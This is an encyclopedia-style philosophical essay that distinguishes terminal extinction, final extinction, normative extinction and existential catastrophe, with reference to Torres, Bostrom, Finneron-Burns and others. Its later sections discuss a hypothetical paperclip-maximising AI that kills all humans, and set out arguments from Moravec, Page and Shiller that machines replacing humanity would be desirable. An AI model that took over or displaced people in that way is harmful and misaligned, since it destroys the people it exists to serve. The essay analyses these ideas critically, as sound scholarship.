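# Terminal extinction, final extinction and existential catastrophe

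## The three terms and where they come from

Terminal extinction, final extinction and existential catastrophe are three terms for outcomes in which humanity dies out or loses most of its future. The first two come from the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who works on the history and ethics of human extinction. The third belongs to an older line of work that the philosopher Nick Bostrom began in 2002. People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity may mean any of the three, and they often don't make clear which. Dividing the subject into these three terms is not standard in any field.

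Suppose computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines, and the human population then dwindles, without any war or massacre, until nobody is left. The machines repair themselves, build more machines and carry on for millions of years. Torres (2023) describes a shorter version of this case in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an article for the magazine *Salon*. Homo sapiens has disappeared for good, so this is terminal extinction, but it is not final extinction because the machines have taken humanity's place. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on how valuable the machines' future is. If the machines lead rich conscious lives, some philosophers would say that little of value has been lost, and a few would call the change an improvement. If the machines feel nothing, many of the same philosophers would say that the outcome is as bad as an empty Earth.

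### The basic vocabulary

Terminal extinction happens when Homo sapiens disappears entirely and forever, whether or not anything succeeds it. A species that vanished for a century and then returned, say because a machine regrew it from stored cells, would not have undergone terminal extinction. Final extinction is terminal extinction in which humanity also leaves no successor, so a terminal extinction need not be final.

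An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future, by extinction or otherwise, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Humans might survive in large numbers but permanently lose control over their future, which writers on AI call disempowerment. Many of them would class this as an existential catastrophe. Establishing that a terminal or final extinction had happened would require finding out who was left, while establishing an existential catastrophe would also require a view about what makes a future good.

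A successor is a being or population that takes humanity's place. Torres uses the word very loosely in the *Salon* article, for anything that comes after us. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, would therefore be humanity's successor if it killed everyone, even if it did nothing afterwards except make paperclips. Oddly, the killing would then be a terminal extinction but not a final one.

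Other authors set conditions on what can be a successor. Some require it to descend from us, some require it to be conscious, and some require it to have moral status, meaning that it counts morally for its own sake. A posthuman is a being descended or built from humans that has changed so much that it is no longer Homo sapiens. It would easily meet the descent condition, but a machine designed from scratch might not. Torres has a separate name, normative extinction, for the case in which successors replace humans but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness, as in the unfeeling version of the machine case.

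Authors also differ over who belongs to humanity. A narrow definition includes only Homo sapiens, while a broad one also includes successors that meet some condition. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for instance, require a moral status at least comparable to ours.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, draws a further distinction between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the state that follows it. Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic ended the species, but for different reasons. One may be thinking only of the suffering and early deaths of roughly eight billion people, and the other mostly of all the people who would never live. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, tend to put most of the weight on the second concern.

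### Biology and Bostrom

Biologists already distinguished species whose last members die without offspring, as the dodo's did, from species that disappear because the whole lineage slowly changes until taxonomists give it a new name. They call this change anagenesis, and they sometimes call the disappearance pseudoextinction, since no population died out. If Homo sapiens evolved into something else, that would be terminal extinction on the definition above, but a palaeontologist might call it only pseudoextinction. In the *Salon* article, Torres compares terminal extinction to the fate of the dinosaurs and the dodo, a slightly awkward pairing because the dodo left no descendants, whereas birds descend from one group of dinosaurs.

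Unlike Torres's terms, the biological distinction depends entirely on descent. A population of machines shares no genes with its makers, so a biologist would group the machine case with the dodo, as a lineage that ended. In Torres's terms, the dodo went through final extinction, but the humans in the machine case did not.

Bostrom shifted attention from the species to its future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A catastrophe that everyone survives can therefore qualify if it curtails that potential enough. Because the definition refers to intelligent life rather than Homo sapiens, the death of every human might not qualify if other intelligent life from Earth carries on with its potential intact.

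The same paper uses "terminal" in an unrelated sense, which can confuse people who read both Bostrom and Torres. Bostrom classified risks by scope and severity, and required an existential risk to be terminal in severity. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, pointed out that Bostrom's "terminal" does not have its dictionary meaning, because it covers events that permanently and drastically reduce people's quality of life as well as events that kill them. An event can therefore be terminal in Bostrom's sense even if everyone survives it, whereas nobody survives a terminal extinction in Torres's later sense. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that a test of global scope and terminal severity is needlessly strict and treats violent events of planetary scale as a lesser class of danger.

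Bostrom revised the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and two of the words he added matter for what came later. The extinction must now be "premature", meaning well before the latest date that physics would allow, and the potential must be for "desirable" development. Some qualifier like "premature" seems necessary, because no civilisation can outlast the physical conditions for life, and without it every possible future would end in an existential catastrophe. The word "desirable" makes explicit that nobody can apply the definition without deciding which futures are worth wanting, which was already true of the 2002 version.

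### Two counterexamples from 2015

Torres's 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, was the first step toward the later list of extinction types. Torres then published as Phil Torres. By Torres's account, two definitions of existential risk were in use. One was Bostrom's, and the other, which Torres thought more common in practice, equated an existential risk with a threat to the survival of our species. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge used the second definition on its website, and Bostrom sometimes wrote as if he did too.

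Torres built a counterexample for each. In the one against the species definition, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a new species, which Torres calls *Gedanken experimentus*. Its members are more intelligent, wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are, and nobody has to die early for them to evolve. But Homo sapiens no longer exists, so anyone who equates existential risk with the extinction of the species has to count this good outcome as an existential disaster. Torres named this the Problem of Good Extinction.

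The case against Bostrom's definition is a thought experiment in which someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a supercomputer, where it runs far faster than a brain. The mind copies itself, and the copies, which inherit its extremism, improve themselves until they are as far above us as we are above guinea pigs. They destroy humanity, then colonise space, grow rich and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, and so has its potential, at least by the standards of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond human nature. On a literal reading of Bostrom's wording, no existential catastrophe has occurred, even though our whole lineage has met a violent end. Torres named this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

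As Torres noted, each definition gives the right answer in the case that defeats the other. The essay ends with a tentative third definition, on which the group at risk is our current population "or any future population that we care about". This gives the expected verdict in both cases, since we would presumably care about *Gedanken experimentus* and would not accept the extremists as our replacements. But it does so by writing the answer into the definition, so people who care about different successors will disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened. Torres had already made a similar complaint about Bostrom's word "potential". An anarcho-primitivist could hold that life reaches its full potential when humans go back to hunting and gathering, and no fact would settle the matter.

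The later terms do not fix this by themselves. Both 2015 cases are terminal extinctions, but neither is final, because each leaves a successor. The most obvious difference between them is that only one involves mass killing, which neither "terminal" nor "final" captures. This is one reason why we need the distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct as well as the types of extinction.

### From *The Precipice* to a list of six

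The philosopher Toby Ord brought Bostrom's idea to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord treats human extinction as one of three main types of existential catastrophe, alongside an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. His classification does not distinguish extinction with successors from extinction without them.

*Human extinction*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, shows that gap. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The entry's June 2022 version defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of Homo sapiens, then refers to Ord's three types. But Ord also writes that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential. If a gradual replacement by posthumans counts as destroying the species, it is human extinction by the wiki's definition and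 quite possibly a success by Ord's. If it doesn't count, the wiki's definition depends on a condition that the entry doesn't state.

Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) is a 542-page history of the science and ethics of the subject that began as a doctoral dissertation at the Leibniz University in Hannover. Its copyright year is 2024, but Torres dates the publication to 14 July 2023, and other authors cite it under both years. A chapter called "What Is Human Extinction?" discusses the definition at length. Torres distinguishes at least six types of extinction that humanity could undergo, rather than looking for one correct definition. The names Torres has used for these types include terminal, final, normative and premature extinction.

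The *Salon* article appeared on 11 June 2023, about a month before the book, so the public saw the short version of the list first. Torres wrote it in reply to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Torres judged that only three of the six or more types of extinction mattered for that debate: terminal, final and normative. The article criticises a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the TESCREAL bundle, after the movements' initials. Torres claims that people in these movements care about final and normative extinction, the only types they would consider an existential catastrophe, and are largely indifferent to terminal extinction as such.

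In Torres's scheme, existential catastrophe is therefore a judgment that certain thinkers make about some types of extinction and not others, rather than a third type of extinction. Torres reports this judgment without sharing it. Torres's claim also allows for existential catastrophes other than final and normative extinction. For example, the article quotes Bostrom's suggestion that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human biology might be an existential catastrophe, even though humans would live on unaltered for as long as they could and no type of extinction would have occurred.

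It is harder to judge how well the claim fits the people it describes. In the 2015 essay, Torres said that Bostrom does count the extremist takeover as an existential risk, and that *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on advanced AI, is largely about preventing such an outcome. Yet the takeover leaves successors who, as described, are conscious and thriving. It is a normative extinction only if successors ought to have something further, such as a decent regard for the people they replace. The three-way list can cover the case only by stretching "something they ought to have" quite far.

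Torres's attitude to replacement also changed between the two pieces. In 2015 Torres thought the arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* looked desirable, and mentioned having written about scenarios in which annihilation by future AIs might be morally recommendable. By 2023 Torres was telling readers who value Homo sapiens to be wary of anyone who thinks this way. Torres distinguishes extinction with successors from extinction without them in both pieces, so a reader can accept the distinction without sharing either attitude.

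### How far the terms have spread

Few people besides Torres seem to have used the terms. Two days after the *Salon* article appeared, a post on the Freethought Blogs network, *they might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023), quoted the three definitions word for word but did not argue with or amend them. Torres was also the one explaining the terms in an October 2023 conversation with the sociologist Steve Fuller, which covered four of the types. The show notes for FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* list terminal, final, normative and premature extinction in turn, with about a minute for each.

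Philosophers who work on the same problem have tended to start with the meaning of "humanity" rather than the meaning of "extinction". In *‘Humanity’*, an article for *The Monist*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement about what "humanity" means in discussions of its extinction. She cites an essay that Torres wrote for *Aeon* and explains that it covers the senses of "extinction", while her article covers the senses of "humanity". She adds that the two questions are inseparable, since nobody can tell whether humanity has gone extinct without knowing what humanity is.

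Torres has since changed terminology. *Four Key Concepts* does not use "terminal" and "final" as names for types of extinction. It contrasts the extinction of Homo sapiens with the extinction of humanity on a "broader definition" that includes our successors, sometimes only if their moral status is comparable to ours. The older terms translate into the newer ones with little loss. Human extinction on the narrow definition is terminal extinction. On a broad definition that admits any successor, it is final extinction. If the broad definition admits only conscious successors, human extinction includes both final extinction and those normative extinctions in which the successors lack consciousness.

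The change moves the ambiguity from one word to another. In the machine case, someone using the older vocabulary would say that humanity has undergone terminal but not final extinction, and a listener who knows the terms can infer that all the humans are dead. Someone using a broad definition can describe the same events by saying that humanity has survived. Torres concedes in passing that the terminology is confusing, because posthumans also count as humans on the broad definition. A listener told only that humanity survives a scenario cannot tell whether any members of Homo sapiens are still alive.

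## Terminal extinction: the end of Homo sapiens

Terminal extinction means that no member of Homo sapiens is left and that none ever exists again. The first condition alone is close to what biologists mean by extinction. IPBES's *extinction*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body that assesses the world's biodiversity, defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died and sets no condition about what happens afterwards.

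Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a similar minimal definition of human extinction. Human extinction has occurred if there were tokens of the type "humanity" at some time T1 and none at some later time T2. A type is a kind of thing and a token is one instance of it, so every living person is a token of the type Homo sapiens. The definition works with either a narrow or a broad reading of "humanity", and on the narrow reading it amounts to the first condition of terminal extinction.

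Suppose a pandemic kills everyone in 2100, but automated freezers preserve some human DNA, which machines use in 2300 to grow a new generation of children. By the minimal definition, humans went extinct, because there were humans in 2099 and none in 2200. But this was not a terminal extinction, which requires that humans be gone forever, meaning that there is some time T2 such that no token exists at T2 or at any later time. If the freezers had held embryos instead of DNA, even whether humans met the minimal definition of extinction would be disputable, since some people would count a frozen embryo as a living member of the species.

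One could also ask whether the children belong to Homo sapiens. If a species is a type, they do, because they have the right characteristics. Some philosophers of biology instead think of a species as a lineage, a particular stretch of ancestry, and they might question whether the lineage continues across a gap of two centuries. But the children's DNA comes from people who lived before the gap, so the children would probably belong to the species on that view too.

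An observer who found an empty Earth in 2200 could confirm extinction in the minimal sense, but could only predict that it was terminal. "Forever" is also a very strict requirement. In 2015, Torres objected to the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition of existential risk because it excludes a civilisation that is crippled for billions of years and then recovers. The same objection applies to Torres's own "forever", since even a billion years without people would not count as terminal extinction if a machine later recreated the species. After an asteroid impact, the second condition would hardly matter, because nothing would be left that could bring humans back. It matters more in AI scenarios, where a machine that outlived us might keep the means to do so.

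### Cases at the edge of the species

A catastrophe that left 100 people alive could still lead to human extinction. Torres notes that a population below its minimum viable size would lack the genetic diversity to persist, and puts that size for humans at perhaps as low as 150 and as high as 40,000, without citing a source for either figure. The range may be wide partly because conservation biologists usually define a minimum viable population by a chosen probability of surviving for a chosen period, and a higher probability or longer period requires a larger population.

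On any figure in that range, the 100 survivors are probably doomed. But the species has not ended while any of them is alive, even if the only one left is sterile. It is much harder to say when its end became inevitable. Biologists have a looser term for such cases, "functionally extinct", which IPBES notes may be used of a species whose numbers are too low for it to have any functional importance. Some forecasting questions use a population cut-off for similar reasons. These conventions are useful, but a species can meet either one without having undergone terminal extinction.

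The same applies to a population that shrinks because people have few children. Torres points out that extinction would not require everyone to be childless, since a population whose fertility stays below replacement will eventually disappear. But people could still decide to have more children until quite late in the process.

It is harder to say when a species ends if it gradually evolves into another. Every child belongs to the same species as its parents, yet after enough generations the descendants clearly belong to a different one. The page *Defining Extinction* on the website Recently Extinct Species describes the dividing line as largely arbitrary. Taxonomists could therefore agree that Homo sapiens had ended even if there were no fact about which century it ended in.

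Torres similarly argued in 2015 that every form is transitional in evolutionary biology, and that Homo sapiens was never going to be permanent. If that is right, terminal extinction is close to certain in the long run, and someone who wants to prevent it can only hope to delay it or influence how it happens.

Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in this kind of ending, because evolution would probably give the new species greater capacities than ours, and so more of everything else these scholars care about. This seems too quick, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and greater intelligence need not do that. One of her own examples, taken from Bostrom, is a future in which humans evolve to be extremely numerous and unintelligent.

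Genetic engineering could produce a new species much faster. Torres describes a case in *Salon* in which people alter their genes so heavily that posthumans arise within one or two generations, and the remaining members of Homo sapiens then die out. The speed removes only some of the vagueness about where one species ends and the next begins. A child with one edited gene would still be considered a member of Homo sapiens, but it is hard to say how many edits would change that.

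Bostrom mentions the ability to interbreed as one biological test of species membership. But rearranged chromosomes might stop someone from having children with unmodified people while leaving that person otherwise just like us. Someone else might live for a thousand years and think far faster than we do, yet still be able to have children with unmodified people. The test would put the first person in a new species and keep the second in ours, roughly the opposite of what most of us would expect.

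Torres allows that "legacy humans" who decline the modification might live alongside posthumans, and the species has not ended as long as any of them remain. But if adults could alter themselves thoroughly enough, Homo sapiens might disappear without a single death. This would be terminal extinction on Torres's wording, under which the species only has to disappear, but not extinction on the IPBES wording, under which all the individuals must have died.

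Uploading raises a similar problem. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's definition of an upload as a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. A successful transfer would preserve the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If everyone uploaded and no human bodies remained, Homo sapiens would be gone on any ordinary biological test, because uploads have no cells and cannot interbreed. If the computers also stored human genomes, it would be unclear whether the "forever" condition was met, as it was with the freezers.

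It is unclear in this case whether anyone has died. People who think a person is a living organism will say that everyone died and left a copy behind, while those who think a person survives as long as their memories and character do will say that nobody died. Both groups can accept that the species has ended, so we could not tell from a report of terminal extinction which of them was right.

### Finneron-Burns on humans and humanity

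Finneron-Burns considers the opposite kind of case, in which humans survive but humanity arguably does not. She starts with the *Cambridge English Dictionary* definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together. On that definition, humanity ends when the last human dies. She describes three scenarios in which she thinks the definition gives the wrong result.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves very few people alive, perhaps one man and one woman. They can meet their physical needs and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. A classical total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, would prefer this to extinction if the survivors' lives were worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would wonder what the point was, and doubts that those who try to reduce existential risk would be comforted that a few happy people had survived. She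 adds that nobody can say how many humans make up humanity, or how many grains of sand make a heap.

In The Stupid Virus, a worldwide infection removes people's ability to reason. The victims are still Homo sapiens but no longer have complex language, art or science. In another version, people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. Finneron-Burns argues that anyone who values humanity for its achievements should not prefer these outcomes to extinction, because the achievements stop either way.

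In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government or after a climate catastrophe. Extinction would at least end the suffering. Finneron-Burns suspects most people would say that humanity had not survived, because nobody would be flourishing.

Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends in all three scenarios. One could instead conclude from these scenarios that humanity consists only of certain abilities and achievements, together with flourishing. But uploads or conscious machines might have all of these, and Finneron-Burns does not accept that humanity could continue without any humans. On her definition, it also ends if machines replace us, even if they can do everything that humans can.

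Under Finneron-Burns's definition, the death of the last Homo sapiens always ends humanity, but humanity can also end while billions of people are alive. Oddly, if the world government in Hell on Earth fell after fifty years and people began to live well again, humanity would have gone extinct and then returned, although humans had been there the whole time. Finneron-Burns could avoid this by requiring the loss to be permanent, but her definition of extinction would then cover much of what other authors call existential catastrophe.

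The definition is also at least as vague as the one she rejects. She objects that we can't say how many humans make up humanity, but we can't say how much culture or flourishing humanity requires either. For much of history a great many people lived with hunger, disease or slavery, so it isn't obvious that humanity would always have met the definition.

A more basic problem is that the scenarios may show only that humanity has lost its value. Finneron-Burns notices this possibility when discussing the philosopher Johann Frick. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or part of what makes humanity worth preserving, and her cases fit either reading. On the second reading, humanity survives in Hell on Earth, but in a terrible condition. This seems the more natural description, since there are still people there to rescue.

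She also concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for human extinction to occur. Her definition can't support this by itself. It implies that humanity has ended in both cases, but it doesn't follow that a world of flourishing uploads is no better than an empty one, unless humanity is the only thing that matters.

Her definition is least clear about a species that evolves from ours. Scientists use "human" for any member of the genus Homo, but she restricts the word to Homo sapiens because the other species died out long ago. If a new species of Homo appeared, that reason would no longer apply. Yet she also says that we should not include any other species in humanity, which would exclude even descendants who were better than us in every way.

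### Valuing the species for its own sake

A violent extinction would mostly harm individual people, and we can object to that without valuing the species. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The important difference seems to be that others will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of flourishing lives that could still follow. That view gives no special importance to Homo sapiens, because flourishing lives of another species would also add to the total. Other philosophers think we should conserve existing things of value, including humanity.

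Frick argues for a view of this second kind in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He holds that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, so the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. He thinks humanity is special because of capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and the ability to make and appreciate art. He also wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, so his view gives little support to prolonging Hell on Earth.

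Frick's view can explain why it matters how long humanity lasts. Suppose many trillions of happy people could live either all at once, followed by human extinction, or over a much longer period. If the only reason to avoid extinction is to have more happy people, we have no reason to prefer either future. Frick can prefer the longer one, because cherishing or protecting a valuable thing doesn't require us to want more instances of it, so we can want humanity to last without wanting there to be as many people as possible.

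Finneron-Burns objects that we can't have more instances of humanity, only more humans, so the point about instances must be about humans. But if respecting the value of humans never requires us to create more of them, it allows us to die out. Frick told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She compares humanity to a forest, which we can value without wanting more forests, but which will disappear unless we plant new trees.

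I think the forest comparison helps Frick more than it hurts him. Someone who wants to keep a forest has a reason to plant enough trees to replace the dead ones, but no reason to plant as many as possible. Similarly, someone who values humanity has a reason to want enough new people for it to continue. Finneron-Burns is right that this leaves open how many are enough, but that is a much smaller problem than permitting extinction.

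It is less clear that Frick's argument supports the species in particular. If humanity is valuable for its capacities, then a machine population with the same capacities would seem valuable for the same reason. A defender of the species could reply that we have reason to keep the valuable things we already have, not just to ensure that something equally good exists. Most people would not let someone tear down an old building they loved to put up a slightly better one. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler on a similar idea, that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to persist.

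This is probably the best case for conserving the species. I find it fairly persuasive against a sudden replacement, but it is weaker against slow change. A forest can remain the same forest while its mix of trees shifts over thousands of years, and humanity might likewise remain the thing we value while it evolves into another species. So an argument for conserving humanity does not necessarily apply to every terminal extinction.

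Torres has some sympathy for a view Torres calls "humanism". The article on superintelligence lists it among the views on which humanity's nonexistence is itself a loss, but refers readers to a separate paper in *Synthese* for an explanation. Torres's main position is that extinction is bad because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve. Torres is therefore less committed to defending the species as such than a reader of the *Salon* article might expect.

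The usual reply is that belonging to a species has no moral weight of its own. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species picks out what we have reason to value, and says that changing into something else might be very desirable. Finneron-Burns, who wants to keep human bodies in her definition, accepts that she needs to explain why they matter. It is hard to see why the life of a being with our memories, feelings and relationships should count for less because it had a different number of chromosomes.

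The vagueness of the boundary seems to strengthen this reply, but only against the claim that the value is lost suddenly. If no particular generation is the last to belong to Homo sapiens, it would be strange for something of enormous value to vanish between one generation and the next. Childhood has no sharp end either, yet it can matter a great deal that someone has one. Someone who thinks the species itself is valuable could similarly say that its value fades gradually as our descendants become less like us.

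Finneron-Burns relies on a different answer, which she takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It can matter to us that humans, rather than robots, make art and discover things because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe. Similarly, a parent can have a special reason to care for their child without thinking that the child is objectively more important than other children.

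In a paper for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Toby Handfield also argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons to continue, but that these will probably reverse with time and favour a faster end to the species. Our descendants might then face a conflict between what they owe to each other and what they ought to do impartially.

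But partial reasons do not always favour Homo sapiens. If the last unmodified people had posthuman children, they would presumably care more about those children than about whether they were classified as the same species. Kinship gives those parents a strong reason to resist violent replacement by strangers, but perhaps very little reason to resist a change within their own families.

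## Final extinction: the end of Homo sapiens and of any successor

Whether an extinction is final depends on what counts as a successor. In *Salon*, Torres loosely defines a successor as "anything that succeeds or comes after us". If an asteroid killed every human but rats and crows survived, most people would call the extinction final. Taken literally, though, Torres's definition would make those animals our successors, and an extinction would be final only if nothing outlived us.

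Torres presumably doesn't mean this, because the same article defines final extinction in terms of successors "that take our place". Rats would not take our place in any interesting sense, but an AI that controlled the planet after killing us would. Even on this reading, the test sets no conditions on what a successor is like, how it treated us or how long it lasts. If an AI killed everyone and broke down a week later, final extinction would occur only when it broke down.

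### Stricter tests

Other authors include their conditions in their definition of "humanity", so a broad definition has much the same effect as a test for successors.

In 2013 Bostrom defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which can include species not descended from Homo sapiens. If an asteroid killed all humans and crows evolved into city builders fifty million years later, those city builders would count as humanity. Humanity would then have disappeared and returned, even though Homo sapiens was still extinct.

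*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) counts successors as human only if they descend from us. It uses "human" for Homo sapiens and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. This definition appears in a footnote to the paper's estimate of how many lives the future could hold, and the estimate depends heavily on it. For a civilisation that spreads across the Milky Way, the paper gives 10³⁶ future lives if digital life is impossible and 10⁴⁵ if it is possible. In the larger scenario, perhaps one life in a billion would be biological, so counting only Homo sapiens would leave out nearly all of the future that Greaves and MacAskill want to protect.

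It isn't obvious what "descendants" means here. Since they can be non-biological, they need not share our genes, and perhaps it is enough that we made them. But one might also want them to inherit something from us. Finneron-Burns cites a case from Frick in which each human generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks the species survives in this case but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If he is right, a machine that knew nothing about us would hardly continue humanity just because we had built it.

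Ord sets a different condition, which Finneron-Burns also quotes. He says he talks about humanity because humans are the only beings that we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that the term should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

The simplest of these conditions is that a successor must be conscious. Consciousness can't be the whole test, because rats are probably conscious too, and in practice people combine it with other conditions. According to Torres, many transhumanists and longtermists define humanity as Homo sapiens plus any successors we have that are conscious and have a certain moral status.

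### The paperclip case

Suppose engineers give a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone because their bodies contain useful atoms, even though it has no hostility towards people. It then turns the Earth and other planets into paperclips until the matter runs out. Torres discusses this standard example without endorsing it, and is quite sceptical of the arguments that AI will kill us all.

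By Torres's test, the AI is our successor, so the extinction is terminal but not final. As Torres points out, Homo sapiens would be gone precisely because we had avoided final extinction, since our successor killed us. This follows from the definitions, but few people would expect an extinction described as "not final" to include one in which an AI turns the planet into paperclips.

Torres argues that under Bostrom's definition, too, "humanity" could survive the death of every human. A superintelligent AI would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so it would qualify as "humanity" if it also counts as a form of life. Bostrom would still call the outcome an existential catastrophe, because so much desirable potential would be lost.

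Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, we need to know the AI's moral status to classify the case. The AI is probably our descendant, because we made it. If it also has at least our moral status, human extinction has not occurred, and Torres says the killing would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone. If it has no moral status, human extinction has occurred. How the AI spends its time matters only if a being's moral status depends on what it cares about.

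If we ask only whether the AI is conscious, we will usually get the same answer as Greaves and MacAskill. An AI that isn't conscious is not a successor by either test, so the extinction is final. But an AI with only the awareness of an insect would be conscious without having a moral status comparable to ours, which Greaves and MacAskill require of a successor.

Ord's condition gives the clearest answer. An AI that could never be motivated by moral reasons is not a moral agent, whether or not it feels anything, so it can't continue humanity. This answer is probably the closest to most people's reaction to the case, but the condition would also exclude gentle, happy creatures that couldn't reason about right and wrong.

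### Normative extinction

Under Torres's loose test, a paperclip AI and a civilisation of thriving posthumans both count as successors. To tell them apart, Torres needs the concept of normative extinction, in which successors lack something they ought to have. The paperclip case is a normative extinction. According to Torres, it would be just as catastrophic as leaving no successor at all for the people whose views the article describes.

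The definition says successors ought to have an attribute "that one considers to be very important", so each speaker has to decide which attribute that is. Torres's stated reason for calling the paperclip case a normative extinction is that the AI would do nothing but make paperclips. That reason would apply even if the AI were conscious and enjoyed making them. Someone who cares only about the amount of happiness in the universe might call such an AI an acceptable successor.

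Others would ask for much more than happiness. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as saying that he would ultimately trade humanity for superintelligences that still care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun, if this were the only way, and a reliable way, to get them. A solitary AI would not meet his conditions, however happy it was, because it would have nobody to care about.

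The term also doesn't handle matters of degree very well. If half of a machine population were conscious, or all of it were about as conscious as mice, it would be hard to say whether our successors "lacked" consciousness. They might also lose it later. A machine civilisation with rich inner lives could redesign itself to save energy and have no conscious members a thousand years later. We could call this a delayed normative extinction.

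### Consciousness and the problem of checking

Torres explains the importance of consciousness by comparing our world with a second one that looks exactly the same. Its inhabitants do research, play music and support sports teams, but none of them has any experiences. Philosophers call such beings philosophical zombies. Torres says most people in the movements under discussion would consider the second world utterly valueless.

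That conclusion depends on the view that nothing has value without someone to experience it. Some philosophers think that works of art may be valuable for their own sake, and Torres notes that our museums would fall into disrepair if we vanished. Unfeeling machines could maintain the museums. Someone who values art for its own sake therefore has at least a small reason to prefer the machines to an empty planet, though it would be strange to think that the machines made up for the loss of everyone.

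The two worlds also show why it is so hard to check for consciousness. They are identical from the outside, so we could not tell them apart by observing behaviour. We face a version of this problem with other people and animals, but there we can at least appeal to their similarity to us. The philosopher Derek Shiller suggests doing the same for machines in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). If a creature behaves much as we do, and does so because of similar cognitive processes, we should think that it has similar experiences.

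This argument needs the system to resemble us in both its behaviour and its inner workings. It would give us fairly good evidence about an accurate emulation of a human brain, but much weaker evidence about a system that behaved like us and worked very differently inside. A system trained on human writing could describe pain convincingly because millions of people have described it. Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to think we can never know whether we have created artificial minds.

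Greaves and MacAskill say that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the idea that consciousness is not essentially biological, and that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that digital sentience will not occur. Their argument needs only a small probability of digital sentience, because even that greatly raises the expected number of future lives. We can infer very little from this about whether any particular machine is conscious.

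We would need much more confidence that machines were conscious before letting them replace us. Suppose we thought there was a one-in-five chance that they were conscious, and that their future would be ten times as good as ours if they were and worthless if they weren't. The expected value of replacement would be twice that of carrying on as we are. Someone who only maximised expected value would therefore go ahead, even while believing that the most likely result was a world with no conscious beings.

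Most people would find this reckless, and even someone who accepts the numbers has a good reason to avoid the gamble. Humans could live alongside the machines for a few centuries and keep studying them. If the machines turned out to be conscious, they could still replace humans then, but nobody could reverse a mistaken replacement. Waiting would mean some centuries of somewhat worse lives, which is a small loss if the machines' future lasts for millions of years.

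### The case for replacement

Some writers hope for humanity's replacement. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* that our "artificial progeny" would usurp the human race and that self-improving machines would dominate a "postbiological" world. Torres quotes him as cheerfully concluding that the human race is in its last century and suggesting how to help the process along. The word "progeny" is important to this view because, if the machines are our children, their taking over is no more a defeat than any generation's taking over from its parents.

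In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, sees digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thinks the outcome will almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free. The wording may not be Page's own. Page also argues that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy. Torres agrees, because space is so hostile to biological creatures and the distances are so great. But digital beings could spread through the galaxy while we stayed on Earth, so it doesn't follow that they must replace us here.

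Shiller offers the most careful argument. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices, such as cruelty, arbitrary biases and insatiable desires. The machines need not age or fall ill. Since resources are finite, the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support better lives if used for artificial creatures.

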